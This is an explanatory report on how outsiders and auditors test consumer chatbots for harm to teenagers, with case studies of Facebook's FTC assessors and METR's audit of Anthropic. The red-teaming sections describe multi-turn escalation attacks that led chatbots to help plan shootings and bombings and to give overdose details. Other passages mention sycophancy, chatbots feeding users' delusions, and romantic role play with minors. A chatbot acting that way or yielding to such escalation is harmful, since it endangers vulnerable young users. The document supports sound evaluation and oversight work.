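The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ten chatbots with CNN in November and December 2025. In 18 scenarios, testers posed as 13-year-old boys planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They used one account in the US and one in Ireland, and collected more than 700 responses. Eight of the ten chatbots helped plan the attacks. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Perplexity and Meta AI helped almost every time, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI mostly refused. Meta told CNN it had since made a fix, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced newer models.

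*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* reports 75 conversations with 25 chatbots, 15 of them companions. In each conversation, a simulated teenager described a crisis involving self-harm, sexual assault or drugs. Only nine of the chatbots had age verification. According to the summary in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), the companion chatbots did worse than the general assistants on appropriateness, empathy, clarity, escalation and referral to help. Three conversations per product are too few to rank individual apps, but the comparison between the two groups is more reliable.

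Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) published a particularly detailed method in *Online Harms AI Audit*. They ran 420 conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in English and French. An open-source model played the user, starting with an innocent question and working towards a harmful request. Another model, from a company whose chatbots were not being tested, scored the replies from 0 to 1. An attack counted as successful if a reply scored at least 0.75, which meant that the chatbot did not refuse and that its reply scored at least four out of five for both conviction and detail. Human reviewers then read scored transcripts to check that the scoring model rarely made errors.

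Attacks succeeded in 67% of runs on Gemini's app, 38% on ChatGPT's and 5% on Meta AI's. In two of six attempts, Gemini's app completed a case file on a fictional 14-year-old's overdose, including the dose. The accounts were new but were not presented as belonging to teenagers. The attacker behaved like a determined user who knows how to get past a refusal, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the apps respond when a sad 14-year-old asks a direct question.

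Meta AI was among the worst products in CCDH's test but the most resistant app in this one. It may have improved between the tests, since Meta switched it to the Muse Spark model in April 2026. The two groups also tried to provoke different harms in different ways. An outsider cannot tell how much of the difference in results each of these factors explains.

The results on OpenAI's models conflict too. Better Internet for Kids (2026) reports that when CCDH put its earlier questions on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-5, the share of harmful answers rose from 43% to 53%. But *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT-5 showed only about a third as much bad behaviour as ChatGPT-4o when both ran in the ordinary chat window. That study used long conversations with simulated users who were slipping into delusions and conspiracy theories. A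 model can plausibly get better at calming a deluded user without getting better at refusing a direct request for dangerous information.

Some findings are milder. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* tested two chatbots with questions about eating and weight. The chatbots usually discouraged drastic dieting, but gave formulaic advice without asking about the teenager's situation. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, notes that chatbots now respond much better to explicit statements of suicidal intent, but that other tests still found serious failures.

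The wording of the prompts matters. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) criticises existing child-safety tests for imitating children unrealistically, sometimes flagging harmless prompts, and looking mainly for explicit content. A chatbot that gently encouraged a lonely child to stop seeing her friends could pass many of these tests.

### What a test account cannot show

The cheapest way to test a chatbot is through its API, the connection that software developers use. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) used APIs to simulate 32,555 conversations across 18 models, which would be hard to do by hand. In half of the conversations, it told the model that the user was aged 13 to 17. However, API results may not match what the app does. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to the API and app versions of seven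 systems, and the apps scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average. On a test of sycophancy, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28 points worse in the app. Adding approximate copies of the apps' hidden system prompts to the API did not close the accuracy gap.

A tester who wants to know what a teenager sees therefore has to use the app. There, several things remain hidden.

**Memory and personalisation.** Testers usually switch memory off or start with an empty account, so one conversation cannot affect the next. This makes the results easier to repeat, but it tests the product only as a teenager would find it on the first day. Kirgis and colleagues suspect memory makes delusions worse but could not test this. Testers could keep accounts alive for months and build a plausible history, but they would still see only the replies. The company's log of the full text sent to the model, including stored memories,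 would show which old remarks influenced an answer.

**Age prediction.** In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating whether ChatGPT users are under 18 from signals such as the hours when they are active. The system may not classify a 35-year-old tester working office hours as a teenager. If she poses as a teenager who registered as an adult and the chatbot gives her a dangerous answer, she cannot tell whether the teenage safeguards failed or were never switched on. Registering with a teenage birth date avoids this problem but doesn't test what happens to children who lie about their age. In a survey by Internet Matters, a British charity, 58% of children aged 9 to 12 said they used chatbots despite a minimum age of 13. To show whether the safeguards were on, the company could provide its record of the age group it assigned to each account, along with the predictor's error rates for users whose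 ages it knows.

**Experiments and routing.** Suppose Lark, the invented company, tries a more flirtatious persona on a random 5% of accounts. A tester with ten accounts would have about a 60% chance of never seeing it. Wang and colleagues used several accounts and still could not rule out such experiments. Steel and colleagues found that ChatGPT's app mostly gave them a smaller model than the one they had tested through the API, and sometimes a more powerful one. They could not tell whether the app's better result came from its safeguards or from the change of model. Lark's assignment logs would show which model and experiment each account received.

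**Silent updates.** Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through its API in October 2025 and compared their results with another project's from August, which used the same API and opening prompts. In August the model showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October the ratio was roughly reversed, although the model's name had not changed. To find out what happened, an outsider would need a dated list of every change to the model, system prompt and filters.

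**Long conversations.** Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 exchanges each. Two research assistants graded each reply and agreed only moderately. ChatGPT-4o's referrals to outside help peaked at the fourth exchange and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased towards the end. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. *Persistent Personas?* found the opposite for models playing a character, so an auditor cannot assume that safeguards always weaken with length. Real users may continue for hundreds of messages, which takes a lot of resources to imitate. A company could use its existing classifiers to compare failures at the fifth, fiftieth and five-hundredth message in its own logs.

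Outside tests can measure how often a chatbot fails in testing, but not how common those failures are in real conversations. Surveys help a little, though teenagers may misremember what a chatbot wrote. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 47.1% reported at least one harm from a chatbot and 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Nobody checked what the chatbots had written. Meta told The Wall Street Journal that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to under-18s over 30 days, but that figure counts responses instead of conversations, and outsiders could not check it. A random sample of teenagers' conversations, graded under strict privacy rules, would provide an independent estimate.

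### Terms of use, bans and criminal law

OpenAI's terms prohibit unsolicited safety testing and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to The Next Web. Google also forbids users to bypass its safety filters. Companies can enforce such rules by closing accounts, without going to court. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers, saying it was protecting users' privacy. One of the researchers, Damon McCoy, later testified in New Mexico about Meta's red-team results.

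Lawsuits are rarer but more frightening. X sued CCDH in 2023, partly over how the group had collected data for its reports on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech, and X appealed. Even a successful defence can be very expensive for a small organisation.

The criminal risk is probably lower in the United States, at least for a tester who only opens an account and chats. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case brought by academics who wanted to use fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination, a federal court concluded that breaking a website's terms was not in itself a crime under the act. Since 2022, the Justice Department has also told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy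 may not cover tests of whether a chatbot flirts with children, because such behaviour is not obviously a security flaw. A tester who gets around a technical block after being banned would also be in a weaker position.

The law is much stricter about sexual material involving children. Steel and colleagues tested six of the seven harms listed in Canada's Bill C-34 and left out child sexual abuse material because of its legal status. Canadian law can cover written descriptions as well as images. US federal law has no general exception for a researcher who creates an illegal image to test a filter. Two lawyers who reviewed examples of Meta's prompts for WIRED thought the prompts did not break the law, but a former contractor said colleagues feared they might be generating or keeping abuse material. Outsiders therefore have the least evidence about one of the most serious harms. In November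 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations test whether AI models can produce this material, which seems sensible.

Testing an app is also slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to stay within the companies' usage limits and avoid triggering their bot detectors. At that rate, Meta's 45,000 prompts would have taken 900 hours, or more than five weeks without a break. The research assistants working with Kirgis and colleagues copied messages between the simulated user and ChatGPT by hand.

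### Protecting testers who report what they find

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for such testing. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, and a researcher who lost an account could appeal. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

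*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports on more than security, and a coordination centre that passes each report to everyone affected. Suppose a tester finds that Lark's chatbot explains how to hide self-harm if she says she needs the information for a school presentation. The same trick may work on a dozen other apps built on the same model. At present, she would have to find and contact each company herself, and some might have no address for such reports.

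Companies have only partly adopted these ideas. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws, published a safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid selected researchers to look for ways around particular safeguards, especially those on biological weapons. These programmes do little for someone testing how a companion chatbot flirts with a 14-year-old. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from copyright law for research on AI trustworthiness, reasoning that the obstacles came mainly from companies' terms of service and account bans.

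The main objection is that a safe harbour could shelter abuse. A user caught extracting weapon instructions or sexual stories about children could claim to be a researcher, and so could a competitor copying a rival's model. Chowdhury's criticism of Meta shows this concern is realistic. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting only testers who follow established good practice, without leaving a gap in liability.

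Meta's project would probably fail such a test because it reported no faults to its rivals. But stricter conditions could also exclude people who deserve protection. A journalist may not want to tell a company about an investigation in advance, and a campaign group may have no university to vouch for it. Reviewing disputed bans afterwards would be fairer to them than requiring everyone to register first, if the reviewer is independent of the company.

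### Researchers' access to data in the EU

A safe harbour protects people who test a chatbot but does not give them access to the company's logs. The EU's Digital Services Act may sometimes provide that access. Article 40 lets researchers ask very large platforms and search engines for non-public data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. Detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data, conditions that exclude most journalists.

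The regulator in the country where the company is based decides whether to approve a request for data. For X and Meta, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data or if releasing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

It is unclear whether this right covers chatbot conversations. The rules give examples of data that researchers might request, including users' engagement histories, records of content moderation and the results of A/B tests. The list doesn't mention chatbot conversations, but it is not exhaustive. A researcher could reasonably argue that studying the risk to minors from Meta AI on Instagram requires these conversations. Meta could reply that a teenager's private conversation contains the most sensitive data it holds, and that it could answer the researcher's question with less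 data. A regulator might compromise by giving researchers counts of harmful replies by age group, or by letting them examine a small sample of conversations in a secure environment.

Researchers would also have to show that the chatbot is part of the platform, which is disputed for Grok. That should be simpler for ChatGPT, which the Commission designated in its own right. Article 40 separately gives researchers access to public data on a platform, which would cover Grok's replies in public posts but not private chats. Neither route covers the companion apps eSafety questioned, because the Commission has not designated any of them.

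## Facebook's outside privacy assessors

An auditor with legal rights inside a company could examine logs and settings that testers and academics cannot reach. Facebook, now called Meta, has had to hire such an auditor to review its privacy practices since 2012, one of the longest records of compulsory outside review at any platform company. The reviews covered personal data, not what a chatbot tells a teenager, but they are still useful here because in one of them the auditor approved Facebook's safeguards for a period that included its best-known privacy scandal.

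### Clean reports during a scandal

In 2011 Facebook agreed to settle FTC charges that it had promised users privacy and then repeatedly let other people see their information. The final order required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have it independently audited every two years, according to the FTC (2012). Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). The reports were due in 2013, 2015 and 2017, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*, and all three were favourable. EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order* states that the FTC did not charge Facebook with any violation of the order from 2012 to 2018, despite numerous complaints.

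During those years a personality quiz on Facebook harvested data from about 87 million profiles. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm whose clients included Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, bought the data. Facebook learned of the misuse in 2015, but most of the public didn't hear about it until March 2018.

PwC's third report covered 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017, according to ARN's *PwC had cleared Facebook privacy practices during leak period*. PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" throughout that period and made no exception for Cambridge Analytica.

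### How PwC could miss it

The wording of PwC's opinion partly explains the positive audit. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* quotes the opinion, which based its conclusion on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion". In a review of this kind, the company's managers describe their controls, and the auditor then checks whether those controls exist and work as described. If the managers leave out a control that the company needs, the auditor has nothing to mark as failing.

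PwC may also not have known about the Cambridge Analytica incident. 9to5Mac reports that it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about it or was required to.

The third problem was the scope of the review. The quiz's maker misused the data after it had left Facebook, and a review of Facebook's own controls would not cover that. PwC wrote that it was checking Facebook's compliance with the FTC settlement, not with privacy law in general, according to the Daily Herald. The published version of the 54-page report is so heavily redacted that outsiders cannot tell whether PwC examined Facebook's checks on app developers or saw any source code.

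PwC declined to comment, and it may have done the job the order described. But the FTC (2019) later alleged that Facebook had done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules, and that its privacy programme, which PwC had passed, was not reasonably designed to deal with such risks.

A chatbot company could get a clean report in the same way. Suppose Lark, the invented company, states that a filter checks every reply on teenagers' accounts. An assessor pulls 60 replies from the logs, sees that the filter ran on all 60, and reports that the control is effective. The assessor could report this even if the filter missed 40 of every 100 dangerous replies, because Lark never promised a catch rate and nobody measured one.

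### What the 2019 settlement changed

Facebook settled the new charges in July 2019 for $5 billion and accepted a stricter order, which took effect on 27 April 2020 and lasts 20 years. The terms are in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019). Many of them address weaknesses in the PwC reviews, though each leaves the company some leeway.

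| Weakness | Term in the new order | Room left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor relied on managers' statements | No finding may rest primarily on them, and the assessor must list its evidence and explain why it is enough | Some reliance is still allowed |
| The assessor might not hear of an incident | Facebook must disclose all material facts, and report within 30 days when an outside firm misuses the data of 500 or more users | The 30 days start only when Facebook confirms the misuse |
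| Outside developers misused data | Facebook must check developers' compliance at least once a year | Facebook runs the checks |
| The assessor depended on the company | The FTC must approve the assessor, and only a committee of independent directors can vote to remove it | Facebook still selects and pays the assessor |
| Regulators saw little of the evidence | The assessor must give the FTC its documents within ten days of a request, with no exception for legal privilege | Facebook may keep privileged documents from the assessor |

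The last gap could matter a great deal at a company whose lawyers edit its research. The FTC can get any document that reaches the assessor, so the lawyers have a reason to claim privilege before the assessor sees it.

The independent directors must meet the assessor every quarter, with managers absent for part of the meeting. Mark Zuckerberg and the company's privacy compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the programme complies with the order. A false certification exposes them to civil and criminal penalties, as the FTC (2019) majority explained in its reasons for accepting the deal.

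The order also covers new products, so the FTC may already have a way to see some records about Meta's chatbots. Before releasing a product that poses a material privacy risk, such as one directed at minors, Meta must write a statement describing the data it will collect, the risks, the safeguards, and any safeguards it rejected and why. If Meta gave its chatbot a memory on teenagers' accounts, such a statement should exist, and the FTC could ask for it without starting a new study. The statement would cover risks to the teenager's information, but Meta would not have to discuss whether the chatbot might use a remembered conversation to encourage self-harm.

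### What the second assessor found

Meta selected the consulting firm Protiviti as its assessor, and the FTC and the Justice Department approved the choice. Protiviti's first report covered the six months to 22 April 2021. The FTC included passages from it in the *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, with which it tried to tighten the settlement in May 2023. Protiviti found that the foundations of an effective programme were in place, but that the programme's "gaps and weaknesses" required substantial further work and investment.

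The FTC blacked out nearly every specific fault. The remaining headings show that Protiviti found problems in areas such as risk assessment, incident management and the oversight of outside developers. The FTC considered developer oversight particularly significant because it had led to the previous case. The supporting findings run to more than 1,000 paragraphs in a separate document that the FTC did not release.

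The new rules probably contributed to the change from PwC's clean reports to Protiviti's critical one, but other factors may also have played a part. Protiviti was a different firm, and it was measuring a programme in its first six months, when gaps are usual, against stricter requirements and soon after a record fine.

In 2023 the FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from the data of under-18s. It also proposed to stop Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. The release ban would give an assessor's report immediate consequences, but it is crude. Read literally, it could delay a better self-harm filter for a chatbot because of a gap in staff training.

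Meta called the action baseless. In *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023), it said its programme was working well and its spending on privacy since 2019 would pass $5 billion by the end of 2023. The timing gives Meta's complaint some support, because the FTC was relying heavily on a report that was 22 months old, and Protiviti's first two-year assessment was due under the order only weeks later. A law firm's briefing, *FTC attempts end run to ban Meta from monetizing minors' data* (2023), noted that this would be the third order from a single complaint, which the firm considered unlike any other FTC action in memory.

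Meta filed a 179-page response in April 2024 that objected in part to the FTC's power to change the order. The commissioners addressed those objections in the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025), dated 10 January. No later step appears to be public, so the FTC seems to have neither adopted nor withdrawn the proposed changes more than five years after Protiviti reported the gaps.

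### New Mexico's $25 billion privacy case

On 25 September 2026, a New Mexico jury found that 26 of 29 statements by Facebook and its leaders were misleading (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*). The state had filed the lawsuit in 2021 over Cambridge Analytica and other matters. The statements were made between 2010 and 2021 (The Dispute Index, 2026, *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty*). That period includes the years of PwC's favourable reports, but neither assessor's job was to decide whether Facebook had told its users the truth.

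On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. He wrote that Facebook had intentionally deceived users by falsely promising that they controlled their data. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the judge found Facebook had kept making promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. After the scandal, Facebook had said it would tell users when apps misused their data, but it notified the users of only two apps out of thousands. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that Facebook's misleading statements also covered its outside investigation of app developers.

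The case did not establish that the assessors were negligent, and it was not about chatbots. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that jurors rejected some of the state's claims, including that Facebook had lied about removing Covid-19 misinformation.

The size of the penalty may not stand on appeal. Jurors counted more than 43 million violations by multiplying the number of misleading statements by their potential audiences in the state. That averages about 1.7 million people per statement, although New Mexico had only 1.4 million active Facebook users in 2020. At the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation, the total was about $219 billion, which the judge reduced. Meta had argued for at most $3.45 billion, saying the state never showed that any New Mexican had seen, relied on or been harmed by the statements. Peter Ormerod, a law professor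 at Villanova University, told Knauth and Novak Jones that the method of counting violations was the most vulnerable point on appeal.

Meta says it expects to win an appeal. The appeal could take three or four years, with interest accruing at 15% a year during that time. Mathew has postponed a decision on the independent monitor the state wants. Another New Mexico judge refused to appoint one in the child safety case.

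### Rules for auditing a chatbot

Privacy reviews are a limited model for chatbot safety. An assessor can usually answer yes or no when asked whether an app could read a user's friend list, but a chatbot may respond well to a prompt nine times and dangerously the tenth. Assessing a chatbot therefore requires failure rates and agreed limits, which the Facebook orders do not contain. A two-year cycle is also too slow for a product that can change overnight. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the facts behind them change.

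The Facebook history supports some rules for setting up a review, most strongly that the company should not decide what the assessor tests. PwC could pass Facebook because it measured the company against the company's own description. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors of AI developers to set their own metrics and criteria. For a teen chatbot, the assessor should therefore choose the prompts and make its own list of the product's features.

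The assessor should also test the working product. Facebook told parents that children using its Messenger Kids app could talk only to contacts the parents had approved. The FTC alleged in 2023 that for about a year, a coding error on Android phones had let some children into group chats with people their parents had not approved. The written rule was sound, so reviewing it would not have revealed the error, but a tester with three linked accounts could have found it by starting a group chat.

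Facebook knew about Cambridge Analytica in 2015, which is good evidence that companies should have to tell their assessors about incidents, including those at other companies that use the product or its data. The 2019 threshold of 500 users would be far too high for chatbots, because a single conversation can contribute to a death.

Regulators need a deadline as well. The FTC took 22 months to act publicly on Protiviti's report, and the dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. A rule could give the company 60 days to fix each serious fault or explain why it has not, and the regulator another 60 days to respond. The numbers are debatable, but without a deadline an honest report can have little effect.

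The case for publishing more is also fairly strong. Redactions hid the scope of PwC's work and the substance of Protiviti's criticism, so parents and researchers could learn little from either. An assessor could publish its tests, failure rates and unresolved faults while withholding details that would help someone exploit those faults.

The evidence on who should pay the assessor is weaker. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent exploration of alternatives to payment by the audited company, and an assessor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. But Facebook selected and paid both PwC and Protiviti, and Protiviti was still critical. Changing who pays might help, but it would not have put Cambridge Analytica within the scope of PwC's review.

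## Audits with inside access: METR at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let staff from METR examine internal data and interview employees between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their systems. It worked at Anthropic's invitation, without a legal order like the one that backed Facebook's assessors.

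METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The review did not cover harm to consumers, such as teenagers who use Claude. It is still a good example of what an outsider can learn from a company's unpublished data, and of how much the company can then keep from the public.

### What METR saw and concluded

METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys.

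Anthropic could decline individual requests. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

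That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but was very uncertain about this.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and its own estimate of the company's progress was far lower. An auditor should be just as careful with engineers' confidence that a chatbot's filter works.

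METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the speed-up. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

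The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public wording left out the company's own doubt, though it was not plainly false. Only someone who read both versions could have discovered the omission.

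### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's published assessment. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

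METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is more than they could learn from PwC's redacted report on Facebook. METR acknowledged that readers still have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

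In October, Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) reported that METR could publish its conclusions freely, except for sensitive information. Less than three weeks later, that exception turned out to cover most of the key evidence.

Audits like this can be published with less redaction. Earlier in the year, METR had run a pilot on the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it explicitly noted. The speed of Anthropic's research is probably a more valuable secret than what the pilot covered, because rivals could copy whatever is causing it.

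### What the same access would show about a chatbot

An auditor with the kind of access METR had at Anthropic could compare failure rates across every version of a consumer chatbot, including those the company never released. METR learned when Anthropic's models became available to most of Anthropic's staff. The equivalent for a chatbot is its deployment history, which would probably show whether Meta's users were already talking to the product that failed 66.8% of the Meta red team's tests on child exploitation.

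Comparing public and private reports would be just as useful. Suppose Lark, the invented company, publicly calls sexual replies to teenagers "rare", while its internal report gives a figure of 0.9% of conversations, with a warning that the true figure may be higher. An auditor who read both reports could tell the public that Lark had left out the figure and the warning.

METR's lack of access to unreleased models would matter more in a chatbot audit. If auditors cannot send their own prompts, they have to trust the company's choice of questions and its grading of the answers.

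Anthropic's reason for redacting would be much weaker here. Knowing that Lark's chatbot failed 2.3% of self-harm prompts would not help a rival build a better one. Lark could fairly withhold the exact prompts, the filter settings and teenagers' conversations, but not the failure rate. An audit agreement should not allow a company to withhold that rate to avoid bad publicity or a lawsuit.

### Four levels of assurance

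Brundage and colleagues, three of whom listed METR as their employer, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level states how much confidence an audit can support, given its access and methods. They designed the levels for developers of the most capable models, but the risks they want audited include addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm.

| Level | Access | Reliance on the company's statements | What the audit can support |
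|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public information | Heavy | Conclusions mainly about one system's properties |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, including on how the company manages risk | Less | A broader view of risks across the company |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access to systems and processes | Little; auditors take few assumptions for granted | Conclusions about the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks |
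| AAL-4 | Enough to uncover deliberate deception | Auditors can test whether the company is deceiving them | Ruling out materially significant deception by the company |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for developers of advanced AI generally. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. METR's work at Anthropic had the rich internal data expected at AAL-2, but it covered only one question and depended heavily on the company's records.

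To see the difference between the first two levels, suppose Lark claims that "our chatbot does not engage in romantic role play with minors".

In an AAL-1 audit, Lark gives the auditors its content rules, a description of its filters and ten accounts registered to 15-year-olds. They hold 1,000 test conversations and find no romantic role play. When tests find no failures, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the failure rate at three divided by the number of tests, here 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The auditors can therefore report that this version probably fails in less than 0.3% of conversations like the ones they tried on accounts registered to teenagers. They cannot confirm Lark's claim, because it covers every minor and has no end date.

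**An AAL-2 audit.** The auditors also read logs and launch records, and they interview staff. They learn that Lark turns on its teenage safeguards only when a user registers with a birth date that makes them under 18. Lark's age-prediction software suggests that 30,000 of its 200,000 teenage users have registered as adults. The auditors check the ages of a sample of these users, then find romantic role play in 40 of 2,000 conversations (2%) with those who are minors. Lark's claim is therefore false, although the first audit's result was accurate.

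The auditors could also interview staff to find out whether the managers who approved the claim knew about the 30,000 accounts. They would have to determine whether Lark counts flirting as a breach, which Meta did not do under its old rules.

Neither audit could rule out that Lark had deleted the worst logs or shown the auditors a safer version of the product. Ruling that out would take AAL-4. But for most claims about a teen chatbot, AAL-2 would be a large improvement, and auditors could begin with existing methods.

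### Who pays, who decides and who publishes

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR gets most of its funding from donations and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It refuses donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. An evaluator funded this way can criticise a company without losing its income. But donations may not cover audits of every consumer chatbot, and the companies can afford to pay for them.

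*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) states the company's standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

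A month earlier, after Anthropic promised this arrangement, SE Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. Gyges quoted METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also called METR understaffed and pointed out that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had given METR.

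METR's reviews of Anthropic partly answer the first objection. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey it cited was too small and too crudely worded. In November, METR criticised the August report. An evaluator protecting its friends would probably have been gentler. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. If Anthropic refuses to give it a record, METR can complain in public or leave, but it can't force Anthropic to hand the record over.

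METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic controlled much of the evidence that reached the public. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms for agreements between auditors and companies, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Under their proposal, companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, while the public might see a redacted version.

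Nobody yet licenses AI auditors as these proposals envisage. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialty endorsements. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to oversee the programme, modelled on the board that supervises the accountants of US listed companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

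Audits of consumer AI companies would benefit from specialists in child safety. METR's expertise is in AI agents that escape human control, and a team with that background may know little about how a 14-year-old asks for help. Several organisations could share one audit, with child psychologists reviewing conversations while engineers examine the filters. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face pointed out that access alone does not guarantee a good audit, and stressed evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests.

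### Trade secrets, security and delay

Companies have real secrets to protect. Anthropic says it gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish reasoned conclusions because some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise records that are too sensitive to share directly, though in a chatbot audit, a system built by the company being audited would be an odd choice.

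 Auditors should choose that system themselves.

An auditor that holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target for hackers. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of public models. In May, someone probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

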